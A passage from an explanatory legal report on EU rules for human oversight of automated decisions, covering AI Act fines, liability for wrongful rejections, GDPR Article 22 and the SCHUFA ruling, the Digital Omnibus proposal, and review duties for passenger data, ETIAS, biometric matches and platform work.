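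It makes sense to update the requirement as the research develops, but standards may be a poor way to do this for deployers. The amended Article 40 allows the Commission to request standards on deployers' obligations, but the presumption of compliance covers only the requirements for the system itself. The guidelines that the Commission must issue on Article 26 would apply more directly to the retailer. They would not be binding, but an authority could hardly ignore them when deciding whether a recruiter had the necessary support.

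### Fines

A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to providers that breach Article 14. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the AI Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", the next size up. A retailer with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to €3 million if it counts as a small mid-cap and up to €15 million if it doesn't. The higher maximum of €35 million or 7% applies only to prohibited practices.

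National authorities impose the fines. In Germany, according to Legal 500, the central authority is the Federal Network Agency, while the financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in regulated financial services. When setting a fine, an authority must consider, among other things, how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether it was intentional or negligent, and what technical and organisational measures the company had taken. A retailer that trained its recruiters and gave them enough time can therefore expect more lenient treatment than one that did neither.

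Articles 4 (AI literacy) and 27 (impact assessments) are not among the provisions that carry these fines. Member states must still set penalties for any infringement of the Act, but the ceiling of €15 million or 3% does not apply to breaches of these two articles. Each state also decides how far it fines its own public bodies. Since the duty to carry out an impact assessment falls largely on public bodies, some councils may be able to skip it without being fined.

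### Compensation

A fine goes to the state, and the AI Act gives injured people no claim for damages. They must look to other law.

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. If a state is late, an injured person can't sue a private manufacturer on the directive alone. To make claims much easier to prove, the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and requires it to presume a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage in question. A medical AI system that clinicians cannot effectively oversee, contrary to Article 14, might well be presumed defective once the article applies.

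But the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. According to its preamble, purely financial loss and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to liability. The directive will therefore help a patient whose tumour the software missed, but not a job applicant whom the software rejected.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and has since withdrawn, might have filled part of the gap. It would have let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output, including when a deployer had failed to follow the instructions or monitor the system. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanwashing* that citizens' groups found the proposal too protective of trade secrets, and that it left claimants with a heavy burden of proof. It also excluded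 systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to advertise a "human in the loop" without saying what that human did. On their account, the applicant whom a recruiter rejected might have gained nothing from the directive.

That leaves national fault liability, under which the injured person must normally prove carelessness, damage and a causal link. The rules differ considerably between countries. French law compensates for almost any damage caused by fault, including the loss of a chance. German tort law generally does not protect purely financial interests unless the defendant broke a law intended to protect people like the claimant, and German lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act's duties qualify.

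### A wrong rejection

Suppose that in March 2028 the program fails to count an applicant's trade certificate, gives them 41 points and ranks them 340th. With the certificate, they would have ranked in the top ten. The recruiter has one afternoon for 600 applications and approves the rejection of everyone who scored below 50 without opening a file. Assume also that the program is new enough to fall under the Act.

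The supervisory authority can pursue the retailer under Article 26, and the applicant can prompt this by complaining to the authority. The recruiter's single afternoon is a better basis for the case than the wrong rejection, because it suggests that the recruiter lacked the necessary support. One wrong rejection is not in itself a breach, since the article doesn't require correct decisions. The authority can also pursue the software company under Article 14 if the recruiter had no practical way to notice what the program had failed to read.

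The applicant is in a weaker position than the authority. Nobody has a right to a job with a private employer, and applicants will often get no compensation for an honest mistake in sorting CVs. In France, the applicant might claim for the lost chance of employment, at a fraction of the salary. The applicant can also claim under the GDPR if the retailer infringed it, for instance because the recruiter's approval was a mere formality and the decision was in practice solely automated. The applicant must then show actual damage, which need not be financial.

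The claim is much stronger if the program marked the applicant down for a career break taken for childcare, which may be indirect sex discrimination. Once the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that none occurred. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer's liability for sex discrimination in hiring cannot depend on fault, so the retailer can't avoid liability by showing that it trusted the software. The court did allow national law to cap compensation at three months' salary for applicants who would not have got the job anyway. The facts needed to support a claim are hard to obtain. In *Meister* (2012), the same court found that a rejected applicant has no right under the equality directives to learn whether the employer hired someone else, though a refusal to disclose anything may count against the employer.

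The applicant would find it difficult to claim against the software company. They have no contract with it, the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover the loss, and discrimination law is aimed mainly at the employer. The retailer does have a contract with the company, and can try to recover its own losses if the program fell short of what the company promised.

The recruiter is unlikely to be liable to the applicant, because the retailer is the deployer under the AI Act, the controller under the GDPR and the employer that owes compensation for discriminatory hiring. In France, employees who stay within the task their employer gave them are generally not liable to outsiders, a rule the Court of Cassation laid down in *Costedoat* (2000). The recruiter faces more risk from the retailer, which can issue a warning, try to dismiss them or, in some countries, claim back part of its loss. German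 labour courts limit such claims, so an employee pays nothing for slight negligence, a share of the loss for ordinary negligence and usually all of it for gross negligence. Approving 600 files unread looks grossly negligent if the recruiter had a week to review them, but much less so if their manager allowed only an afternoon.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, named this danger after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame, which protects the system and its makers, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

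One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the command to close it had been sent. The operators thought the valve was shut and cut back the cooling water. Early accounts blamed their error, but the panel's design had made that error easy to make. A recruiter who sees a score of 41 and no sign that the program failed to read a certificate is in a similar position, though far less is at stake.

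EU law counters this in several ways. The AI Act places its duties and fines on organisations, and Article 26 does not let them make someone responsible for oversight without the authority to carry it out. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a third party's mistake contributed to the damage, so a maker of surgical software can't reduce the patient's compensation by blaming an inattentive surgeon. In *juris* (2024), a data protection case, the Court of Justice similarly held that a controller cannot avoid liability merely by blaming a person who acted under its authority.

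These rules protect the victim's claim and, indirectly, the overseer, but they don't stop an employer from blaming the overseer internally. Unlike the Platform Work Directive, the AI Act doesn't protect people who oversee automated decisions from dismissal. Criminal law can also push blame towards individuals, because some countries, including Germany, cannot convict a company of a crime. Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, as warning that oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then avoid accountability for the harm.

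The overseer also faces the difficulty of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier describe. A recruiter who wants to show that the display was misleading, or that nobody could have read 600 files in the time allowed, needs the logs, the work schedule and a record of what the program displayed. The retailer and the software company hold all of these, and the retailer may be free to delete its logs after six months.

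## When can a person insist on a human decision?

Unlike the AI Act's oversight duties, Article 22 of the GDPR sometimes lets the applicant in 340th place demand that a person read their CV. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) read this right as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation that takes such a decision without a valid exception breaks the law even if nobody objects. This matters because many rejected applicants never learn that software rejected them.

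### When does Article 22 apply?

A person can insist on a human decision only if three conditions all hold. The example here is the version of the CV program that rejects everyone below 50 points overnight and sends the emails before the recruiter arrives.

The right applies only if there is a "decision", a word the GDPR doesn't define. The Court reads it broadly enough to include measures that seriously affect a person without changing their legal position. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention", so an automated rejection email counts as a decision.

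The decision must also rest solely on automated processing, meaning that no person has a real influence on the result. The program meets this condition because it rejects people when no staff are there to influence the result.

Finally, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. Cancelling a contract or refusing a state benefit has a legal effect. A job rejection normally doesn't, because the applicant had no right to the job, but it can affect their income for years. In their 2018 joint guidelines on Article 22, the EU's national data protection authorities count denying someone an employment opportunity as a significant effect.

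### Exceptions and safeguards

Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions in three cases:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Consent is a weak basis in hiring because few applicants feel free to refuse, so the retailer would probably rely on the contract exception. The authorities interpret "necessary" narrowly in their guidelines, and a decision isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work. They accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. But the retailer has 600, which a recruiter could read in twenty hours, so its overnight rejections are probably already unlawful.

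Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin. An organisation may base a solely automated decision on such data only if the person explicitly consents or a law that serves a substantial public interest allows it. In either case, the organisation must have suitable safeguards in place.

Where the contract or consent exception applies, the organisation must protect the person's "rights and freedoms and legitimate interests". At a minimum, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The applicant could write that the program had overlooked their trade certificate, and someone at the retailer with the power to change the result would have to review the file. The CJEU held that a law authorising such a decision must itself provide these three rights, along with measures against errors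 and discrimination.

A person who contests a decision may not get it changed, and even a successful challenge may come too late. The GDPR gives organisations a month to respond to such a request, and two more months in complex cases, so the retailer may have hired its store manager before it responds.

The "legitimate interests" that these safeguards protect are the applicant's. Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR uses the same term for one of the grounds on which an organisation can process personal data. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) sets out the test for that ground: the organisation must pursue a defined interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the person's rights must not override it. The retailer may well pass this test for storing and sorting CVs. But Article 6(1)(f) is not among the exceptions in Article 22(2), so the retailer can't rely on it to let the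 program reject people by itself.

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency whose scores lenders use to predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but invoked trade secrecy to withhold the factors and their weights. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected the woman's complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden.

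The Wiesbaden court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already an automated decision. The CJEU held that it was, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was insufficient. The score therefore played a determining role, and calculating it significantly affected the borrower.

The Court was also worried about circumvention of Article 22. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain to the borrower how it scored them. The bank might have to explain but couldn't, because banks generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores. Treating the score as a decision puts the duties on the company that has the information. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that Article 22 then applies to the credit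 agency as well as the lender.

The agency now needs an exception of its own. It usually has no contract with the borrower, so it will often depend on national law. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German provision was good enough, because it regulates the use of scores but not their calculation. The CJEU also held that a national law authorising scoring must respect the GDPR's general principles and can't settle in advance how the interests of agency and borrower balance in every case.

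### The right to an explanation

An applicant who doesn't know why the program gave them 41 points will struggle to contest the score. The preamble to the GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but Article 22(3) leaves it out, so lawyers argued for years about whether it existed. The answer came from Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

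The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet her credit score was good, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts. She wanted to know how the agency had assessed her. In February 2025 the Court held that the explanation must enable a person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025).

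The agency has to explain the procedure and principles by which it used the customer's data to reach the result. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that the agency need not hand over the algorithm. A complex formula would not be an adequate explanation anyway. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For the rejected applicant, a useful answer might be: "The program found no trade certificate. With one, you would have scored 83."

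A company can't defeat the request simply by calling the information a trade secret. It must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. Austria had a rule that generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret. The Court found that rule contrary to EU law, according to datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection blog.

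However, Article 15(1)(h) guarantees an explanation only for automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22, so an applicant can't be sure of getting one if a recruiter actually decided to reject them.

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. If a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the affected person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be based solely on that output, so the right still applies when a recruiter is involved. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers the systems in Annex III except those for critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right.

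Article 86 doesn't entitle anyone to a new decision. The retailer could explain that the program ranked the applicant 340th for lack of a certificate and that the recruiter followed the ranking, and it wouldn't have to reconsider. The applicant would have to use the explanation elsewhere, for instance in a discrimination claim or a GDPR request to correct their data.

It is also unclear when people can start to use this right. Article 86 is not in the chapter on high-risk systems, whose main duties the AI Omnibus postponed, so a lawyer could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But the right depends on the high-risk category, and an applicant would be unwise to count on it before 2 December 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* records that the Omnibus deal also set a new date for the deployer's duty to tell applicants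 that such a system is being used. Until then, they may not know that they have anything to ask about.

### What counts as real human involvement?

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary from a London barristers' chambers, notes that the word has long worried lawyers. If any human contribution were enough to take a decision outside Article 22, an organisation could avoid the rule by having an employee press "send".

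The authorities' 2018 guidelines reject that reading. An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and someone who routinely applies the software's results without any actual influence on them doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A recruiter who sees only the score fails this test, since the CV is relevant data. So does a junior employee who needs a manager's permission to depart from the ranking.

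The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test in April 2023, in cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It argued that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that a specialist team of employees then reviewed each case. The lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber hadn't shown what the reviewers contributed or how well qualified they were. It found their involvement little more than symbolic. In the Ola case, the court also found that the company's software made automated decisions when it docked drivers' fares. Uber was slow to comply with the ruling on account closures, and in October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

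These rulings don't bind courts in other countries, but the approach to proof is sound. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, and only Uber knew what its reviewers did all day. A driver could hardly have proved that an employee in another country hadn't thought about the case. (Platform workers now have more specific rights under their own directive, and the police have a separate counterpart to Article 22.)

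To make the standard more practical, the Dutch data protection authority published guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025, after a public consultation. The guidance offers examples and questions for organisations to work through. The authority's announcement, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), uses loan and job applications as examples. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice, describes the aim as intervention that has a practical purpose and isn't merely symbolic.

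Guidance of this kind helps organisations that want to comply, but it can't remove the uncertainty in the law. *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), the authority's summary of the consultation, reports that respondents wanted clearer definitions of a "decision" and of when one "significantly" affects somebody. Several also asked what legal status the guidance would have. The authority can explain how it reads Article 22, but the courts ultimately decide what it means.

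### The reward for a nominal reviewer

Article 22 stops applying once a human has a real say in the decision. That is sensible, but it gives organisations a reason to add someone who only appears to have a say.

Suppose that 540 of the 600 applicants score below 50. If the program rejects them by itself, the retailer needs an exception, must tell applicants about the automated decision and its logic, and must offer them human intervention. If a recruiter's review counts as real, none of these Article 22 requirements apply. Reviewing the 540 CVs properly at two minutes each would take 18 hours, while clicking "confirm" every two seconds would take 18 minutes. People outside the company can't tell which the recruiter did.

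Perversely, applicants can have less right to a human review when a person was involved in the decision. Someone rejected by software alone under a valid exception can demand that a person look at the case, but someone whose file a recruiter opened for ten seconds can't demand a second look under Article 22 if that counts as real involvement. They keep the general rights to see their data and have mistakes corrected, but neither forces the retailer to reconsider.

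Public bodies face this problem too. The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, uses automated tools to select people or returns for closer inspection. In its response to criticism from the data protection authority, it listed three serious concerns. One was that meaningful human intervention didn't always follow a selection, or that the tax authority couldn't yet show that it did. An authority that can't tell whether its human reviews are meaningful can't safely claim that Article 22 doesn't apply.

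### How far does SCHUFA close the gap?

After *SCHUFA*, having an employee nominally review an automated result is much less useful for avoiding the rules on automated decisions. Before the judgment, a bank could argue that the employee who signed the refusal had made the decision, and the credit agency could argue that the bank had. Now the score itself counts as the decision if it largely determines what the bank does next. In a letter published by the Dutch parliament, the Dutch government interprets the judgment as applying even where a human takes the final decision.

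But the judgment rests on unusually helpful facts. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders use scores. The CJEU didn't examine bank employees at work, and it set no threshold for "strongly". If the recruiter confirms 537 of the 540 low scores, the score plainly determines the outcome. If they invite 60 of the 540 applicants to interview, the outcome still matches the score in almost nine cases out of ten, and nobody knows whether that is enough to meet the test. The applicant would also need these figures, which the retailer holds.

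A high rate of agreement with the program is ambiguous evidence of whether a person made the decision. A recruiter who reads every CV carefully might agree with an accurate program 98% of the time, and one who never opens a file will agree 100% of the time. If courts look only at how often people follow the score, they will wrongly conclude that the careful recruiter merely approves the program's scores. A better test would be whether the recruiter would have noticed and corrected a wrong score. Applying it requires evidence about working methods, such as how long files stayed open and what the recruiter did when the program was plainly mistaken.

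It is also unsettled whether *SCHUFA* covers a score that an organisation produces for itself. The CJEU warned about circumvention in a case involving three parties, where the bank couldn't explain the agency's score. The retailer runs the CV program on its own applicants, so it can't as easily claim that someone else holds the information. But the Court's main reason was that the score determined the outcome, which doesn't depend on who calculated it. Courts should probably extend the ruling to in-house scores, because otherwise a bank could avoid it by buying scoring software instead of scores.

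Too broad a reading would also cause problems, because organisations often use software only to decide what a person should examine. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised the Dutch government that authorities may use automated risk selection without a specific law if officials then assess each case with meaningful human intervention. The authorities must also examine the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically. The advice was controversial, and Van Marum and Struycken (2025), two Dutch junior ministers, answered parliamentary questions about an article on it by the legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt. The government's position is that the advice applies *SCHUFA* to Dutch practice and doesn't weaken it.

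The distinction is defensible, because a low credit score nearly always led to a refusal, whereas a tax return that software picks out may turn out to be in order. But it holds only if the selection does no serious harm by itself and the later review is real. If the office stops a family's benefit as soon as the software flags them, the family is significantly affected before any official has looked at the file. And if officials confirm nearly every flag without reading the file, the flag in effect decides the outcome, as the credit score did in *SCHUFA*. The second condition seems harder to meet, since the tax authority had difficulty proving that its reviews were meaningful.

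*SCHUFA* therefore protects applicants when someone can prove that a score almost always determines the outcome. It does little for an applicant whose reviewer has some influence but too little time to review the case properly.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law that includes a new version of Article 22. The AI Omnibus is separate but came out of the same initiative. The new Article 22 would begin by stating when an organisation may take solely automated decisions, rather than with a right not to be subject to them. It would keep the three exceptions and the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision.

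The most important change is to the contract exception, under which an automated decision could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". At present, the retailer's case is much weaker because a recruiter could read 600 CVs in twenty hours. Under the proposal, that fact alone would no longer defeat its case.

Business groups have welcomed this as a clarification. They have a point, since a person could in theory take almost any decision that a computer takes, and an exception that applied only when no person could do so would be nearly useless. Online lenders in particular want to know whether they may answer a loan application within seconds.

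Critics think the change would remove most of the restriction. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the network of digital rights groups European Digital Rights (EDRi), argues in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that if necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, automation becomes lawful simply because the business model relies on it. The civil liberties organisation Liberties cites the Dutch welfare scandal as a warning about automated decisions. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, adds that weaker GDPR rights could make it harder for platform workers to obtain evidence, even though the directive on platform work would stay in force.

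The criticism of the necessity test is persuasive. A retailer that advertises an answer by the next morning could claim that it needs overnight rejections to keep its promise, and the proposal doesn't make clear why that claim should fail. Yet the proposal would weaken the incentive to employ a nominal reviewer. If the retailer could lawfully let the program decide, it might stop pretending that a recruiter does, and rejected applicants would then have a right to human intervention. Whether they would be better off depends on how many would use that right, and people may not think to ask when they have just been rejected.

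The change may never become law. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, because it appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complained that the Council was trimming the legal text, expanding the preamble and leaving more to the regulators whose strict interpretations had made reform necessary.

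The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the planned GDPR changes without mentioning Article 22. That suggests the Council still doesn't want a major rewrite of the article, though a summary could easily omit a smaller amendment. The loudest dispute is now about a different provision, which concerns an organisation's own "legitimate interests". noyb, the privacy group led by Max Schrems, claims in *AI* (2026) that the Council's text would make processing personal data for AI lawful almost automatically.

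Two European Parliament committees published a joint draft report in June. It largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package. The law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reported on 24 November 2026 that negotiations with the Council could begin only once Parliament had adopted its position (*Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe*, 2026).

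The original Article 22 still applies in December 2026. According to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the heads of state and government had called for agreement on all pending simplification packages before the end of the year. That now looks unrealistic, and Barczentewicz expects the talks to run into 2027 (*Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*).

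## What extra checks apply in policing, at borders and in platform work?

Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act leave open exactly what a reviewer has to do. EU rules on air passengers, travel permits, biometric identification and platform work prescribe a particular human act, such as checking a match before the police receive it. Police decisions in general are subject only to a broader rule.

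### Police decisions

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive, covers police work on crime, which the GDPR doesn't. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. The only exception is for decisions that EU or national law authorises with appropriate safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, is always unlawful.

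Article 11 looks stricter than Article 22 because it has no exceptions for consent or contracts. But a government can itself propose a law authorising its police to automate a decision, so much depends on how well parliaments draft such laws. *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation* (Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, Le Querrec and colleagues, 2026) examined Bulgaria, France, Germany, Greece and Slovenia. It found that none of the five had a sufficiently detailed legal basis for large-scale data analysis by the police, and that all restricted people's rights over their data too broadly. Someone who can't find out that software singled them out is unlikely to ask for human intervention. EDRi, which campaigns against police surveillance, commissioned the study, and most of the research dates from 2023 and 2024.

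Like Article 22, Article 11 stops applying once a person has a real say, and it doesn't specify what that officer must check.

### Air passengers: a person checks every match

The rules on air passengers do specify it. Airlines send their booking data, known as passenger name records, to a Passenger Information Unit in each member state. The unit's software compares the data with databases of wanted people and with pre-determined criteria for suspicious travel. According to the European Commission (2020), these criteria have included routes longer and more expensive than an ordinary traveller would choose, and luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay.

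If the software flags a passenger, Article 6(5) of *Directive (EU) 2016/681 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires an individual review "by non-automated means". The unit may send the passenger's details to the police or another authority only after that review. The receiving authority may not rely on the automated result alone for a decision that seriously affects the passenger.

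The Commission's figures show that this review removed most of the software's matches. In 2019 the software flagged 5,900 of every million passengers and the units passed on 1,100, so about 81% of the flagged passengers were false matches. In 2018 the software flagged 2,500 per million and the units passed on 400, so 84% were false matches. The CJEU summarised both years as "at least five out of six" (about 83%), which fits 2018 and slightly overstates 2019.

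Even at these low rates, the software would flag millions of people a year. The EDPB (2021), the board of EU data protection authorities, applied the 2019 rates to the 924 million passengers who flew within, into or out of the EU in 2018, excluding domestic flights. It estimated that the software would have flagged 5.45 million passengers, of whom reviewers would have cleared 4.44 million and passed on 1.02 million. If the 2018 rates are used instead, to match the year of the passenger data, the software would have flagged 2.3 million people and the units would have passed on about 370,000.

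Most matches are false partly because offenders are rare. Suppose 100 passengers in a million are wanted, and the software finds all of them while wrongly flagging only 0.5% of the rest. It would still flag about 5,000 innocent people, so 98% of its matches would be false. Poor data add to the false matches. The EDPB notes that booking data often lack a date of birth, so the software can't distinguish a wanted man from a passenger with the same name, and sometimes the reviewer can't either.

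A confirmed match doesn't show that the passenger is dangerous. *Passenger data at German police many matches but far fewer hits* (2021) reports interior ministry figures on 3,593 cases in which German officers met the passenger at the airport. In 2,352 of these cases, the authorities only wanted to find out where the person lived, while 460 people were subject to a request for arrest.

### What the Court added

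The directive contains little detail on how to review a match. The CJEU filled this gap in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Belgian human rights group's challenge to Belgium's passenger data law. The Court upheld the directive, but only by reading it so narrowly that the title of one commentary on the judgment, *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, is only a mild exaggeration.

The Court reasoned that automated screening of unverified booking data will always produce errors, so whether the system is suitable at all "essentially depends" on the human check that follows. It then set out what the check requires:

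- Member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules, and the units must set objective criteria for deciding whether a match is real.
- Reviewers must look for discriminatory results as well as false matches.
- The unit may not pass on a match that gives no grounds for reasonable suspicion.
- It must document the review, and it must have enough staff and equipment.
- If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result.

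Under the last requirement, the human's result takes precedence over the system's, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires only that an overseer be able to override the system.

EDRi objected in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* that the judgment allows error-prone suspicion as long as someone reviews it manually. It also doubted that police databases could ever meet the Court's condition that people be added to them on non-discriminatory grounds. The second objection is harder to answer, since a reviewer can see that two people share a name but can't easily see that the police added one of them to the database because of where they live.

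The Court also barred the units from using self-learning systems that change the criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention or review, because the directive refers to "pre-determined" criteria. It also reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, an individual review of the match becomes pointless. The passenger also loses an effective remedy, because they can't show a court that the program discriminated against them.

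It is less clear whether the units may use a model that learned from past data but no longer changes, and whose criteria an official approved before use. The wording of the ban doesn't obviously cover such a model, because it doesn't modify itself. But a large model can be just as opaque after training stops, and the Court's concerns about review and remedies would then apply in full. The safest reading is that a unit may use such a model only if a reviewer can find out why it flagged a particular passenger.

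### ETIAS: a person decides every doubtful application

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will apply a similar rule to people who can visit the EU without a visa. Software will compare their online applications with databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators, and will issue the permit automatically if it finds nothing. If it reports a hit, a central unit at the EU border agency Frontex will verify it. Under Article 26 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), the responsible country's national unit must then process the application manually. The unit may not refuse a permit automatically because an applicant fits a risk indicator.

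The European Union noted in a 2021 amendment to these rules that it is important to report false hits that arise at the central unit. Such reports could show whether the risk indicators work, as the passenger data figures did for airline screening.

None of this has been tried, because ETIAS has not started. In August 2026, Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* reported a postponement with no new date. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has since announced a launch in 2027, according to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!*, but the Commission has not set an exact date.

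The role of AI in ETIAS is also unsettled. eu-LISA, the agency that builds the EU's border databases, has announced that the system may use AI. Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* reports that the agency envisages AI tools handling the whole process of identifying someone as a risk. If they also handled refusals, that would be hard to reconcile with Article 26. Statewatch also sees a conflict with *Ligue des droits humains*. The Court's argument from the word "pre-determined" was about a different law, but its argument about effective remedies rests on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also covers ETIAS.

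According to Statewatch in April 2026, EU information systems in operation before 2 August 2027 need not comply with the AI Act until the end of 2030. A system launched in 2027 could fall on either side of the August cutoff, so it may not have to comply for some time.

### Two people for a biometric match

When software matches a face in a station to a watchlist, Article 14(5) of the AI Act bars the deployer from acting on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule takes effect in December 2027.

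The word "separately" matters a great deal. Suppose a reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If two reviewers make mistakes independently, they will both wrongly confirm only one in a hundred. If the second sees the first one's answer and goes along with it, the rate stays at one in ten. The real rate probably lies somewhere in between, because a close lookalike will fool both. Under the Act's preamble, the system's operator can be one of the two reviewers, and an automatic log entry may be enough to record their checks.

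The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force can't decide this for itself. Even then, the Act forbids the police from basing a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output, so one person still has to be involved.

The exception has practical arguments in its favour. A kidnapper may leave the station before a second officer has looked at the picture, and a small border post may have only one trained officer on duty at night. An officer who stops the person can also ask for a passport, which may establish who they are better than a colleague studying the same two photographs. Police searches also have other safeguards, including prior authorisation by a judge or independent authority in many cases.

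But a false match does the most harm in these fields, where it can lead to arrest, detention or removal from the country. Police and border authorities are also likely to be the main users of this technology. If many states use the exception, the two-person rule will apply mostly to the less common private uses, such as a stadium looking for banned fans. The Act also contains no test for what is disproportionate, so each state can define it for its own police.

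The practical arguments justify a much narrower exception than the one in the Act. A search through last month's camera footage for a burglar can wait ten minutes for a second officer. National law could let one officer act in an emergency and require a second check immediately afterwards, but Article 14(5) does not require legislators to limit the exception in this way.

### Platform work: a human closes the account

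Directive (EU) 2024/2831 covers work that people find through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, and its rules on automated management also protect the self-employed. If, for example, a delivery platform's software flags a courier for suspected fraud because her phone kept losing its location signal, Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate her account, or any other decision that would harm her as much. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) calls this a ban on firing by algorithm.

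Article 10 also requires the platform to have enough staff for effective oversight, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise punish them for doing this work. At least every two years, with workers' representatives involved, it must evaluate how individual automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, it must take the necessary steps, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it.

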